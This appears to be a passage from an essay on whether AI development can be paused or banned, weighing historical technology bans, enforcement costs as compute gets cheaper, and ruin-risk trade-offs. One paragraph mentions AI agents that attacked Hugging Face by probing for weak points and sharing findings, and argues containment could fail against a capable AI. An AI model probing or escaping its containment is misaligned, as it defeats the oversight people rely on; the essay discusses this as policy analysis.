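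Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that new technologies are safe. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that feared technologies each carry a 10% chance of ending humanity or a 0.1% chance. Humanity would survive five such technologies 59% of the time if the chance is 10%, and 99.5% of the time if it is 0.1%. Seeing humanity survive all five should therefore lower that person's probability for the 10% figure only from 50% to 37%.

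Even that small fall may be too large. People can only examine a history in which humanity survived, whether because its technologies were safe or because it was lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this bias. Survivors can learn something from smaller accidents and near misses, but most of the technologies in the table never threatened extinction, so their record is weak evidence about one that might.

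Unlike any of the restricted technologies, AI may also act on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched for weak points and shared what they found, whereas a virus can leak through a torn glove but cannot look for a way out. Containment that is good enough for viruses could therefore fail against a capable AI. However, AI could also help to design its own containment, since models can already help researchers look for flaws in software and in other models.

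### Which cases people choose

AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted, so its cases can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 11 more candidates, from airships to fracking, that the group has not investigated. Studying them all would still not give a success rate. For that, researchers would need a list of technologies that people feared at the time, including those that were pursued anyway.

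Maas is right that forgotten projects bias the record the other way. Nobody knows which bias is larger, because abandoned technologies and failed attempts to stop a technology often leave few traces.

The five older cases in the table are also a biased sample, because each is well known for having been restricted. The table leaves out technologies that governments should have restricted much sooner, such as leaded petrol. Thomas Midgley, whose team later developed CFCs, found that adding lead to petrol made engines run better. Public health experts warned about lead poisoning in the 1920s, but governments only began to remove the lead about 50 years later. Adding leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes to the table would make past fears look much less exaggerated.

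### Does a long ban need a police state?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, distinguishes brief moratoriums, such as the one on recombinant DNA, from those that became indefinite bans, such as the ones on human cloning. In *The possibility of an indefinite pause* (2023), he estimates a 10–50% chance that governments will delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date.

The essay argues that such a ban would probably need a world government. Countries have failed to eliminate tax havens because each haven profits by staying open, and a country that broke an AI ban could profit far more. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as computing got cheaper. A training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations cost about $1 million in 2023. If the price keeps halving every two or three years, even a tenfold increase from a ban on making chips would disappear within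 about a decade. Governments might eventually have to police ordinary computers and the publication of research. Belrose thinks a global pause is unlikely but fears that the institutions needed to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny.

Heninger replies by imagining someone in 1978 who learns that no nuclear plant started in the United States from then on will be finished until 2023. That person might guess that the cause would be a war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship. In fact, ordinary regulators were the cause, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger adds that a ban in the leading countries can slow a whole field, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people and money that do not easily move abroad. If companies could no longer profit from advanced AI, talent would move to other fields and better training methods would arrive more slowly.

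A commenter on the LessWrong version of Heninger's essay objected that AI brings economic gains much faster than nuclear power does, so politicians will find it harder to give up. Heninger acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, so it is useful for thinking about a pause of 100 years but much less useful for one of 1,000 years. A police state might not last that long either, since each generation would have to persuade the next to keep it.

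Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. If a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips to train, and chips do not improve, an unmonitored cluster could train it in the same amount of time after about eight years at the slowest rate, or just over two years at the fastest.

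| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 60 times | 2 |
| 3 times | 8 |
| 1.5 times, if a ban slows research | 22 |

Inspecting large data centres could therefore support a pause of several years, and perhaps two decades if restrictions on research worked, without a police state. An indefinite ban would have to stop something that a small group could eventually do with a few computers, which no earlier ban had to do. Heninger may be right that research would slow enough to keep small groups from gaining this ability, but nuclear power is weak evidence for it because nobody can build a reactor at home. Matthew Barnett accepts that even a police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe.

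### When forgoing AI also risks ruin

Taleb and his co-authors' rule against risking global ruin cannot settle whether to build AI if forgoing it might also ruin humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Heninger quotes, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thought a world without AI had at least a 50% chance of being "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century.

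Those two numbers measure different things. Venezuela's decline has been terrible, but unlike human extinction, it can be reversed. Heninger also considers 50% far too high, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have about a 1-in-30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. It is also unclear whether AI would make such pandemics more or less likely.

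Suppose, generously, that safe superintelligence would eliminate that danger, which would otherwise never change. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lower the total risk over the next 100 years only if the launch itself carried a risk of less than 3.3%. Over 1,000 years, the limit rises to 29%. On these assumptions, the ruin argument can favour building superintelligence eventually, even at considerable risk.

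It can also favour a long delay. Waiting 20 years would expose humanity to only about a 0.7% chance of such a pandemic catastrophe, so it would reduce the total risk if safety research lowered the danger of the launch by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Alexander himself thinks that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer.

*Radical Optionality* criticizes the precautionary principle for giving governments little guidance about what to regulate, and proposes that they prepare to regulate instead. This would preserve option value only if governments acted before anyone released a model that could not be recalled. Pauses can also be hard to end. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became a permanent phase-out. A later government can still repeal a ban, as Belgium did with its nuclear phase-out in 2025, but rebuilding the lost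 skills and factories may take many years.
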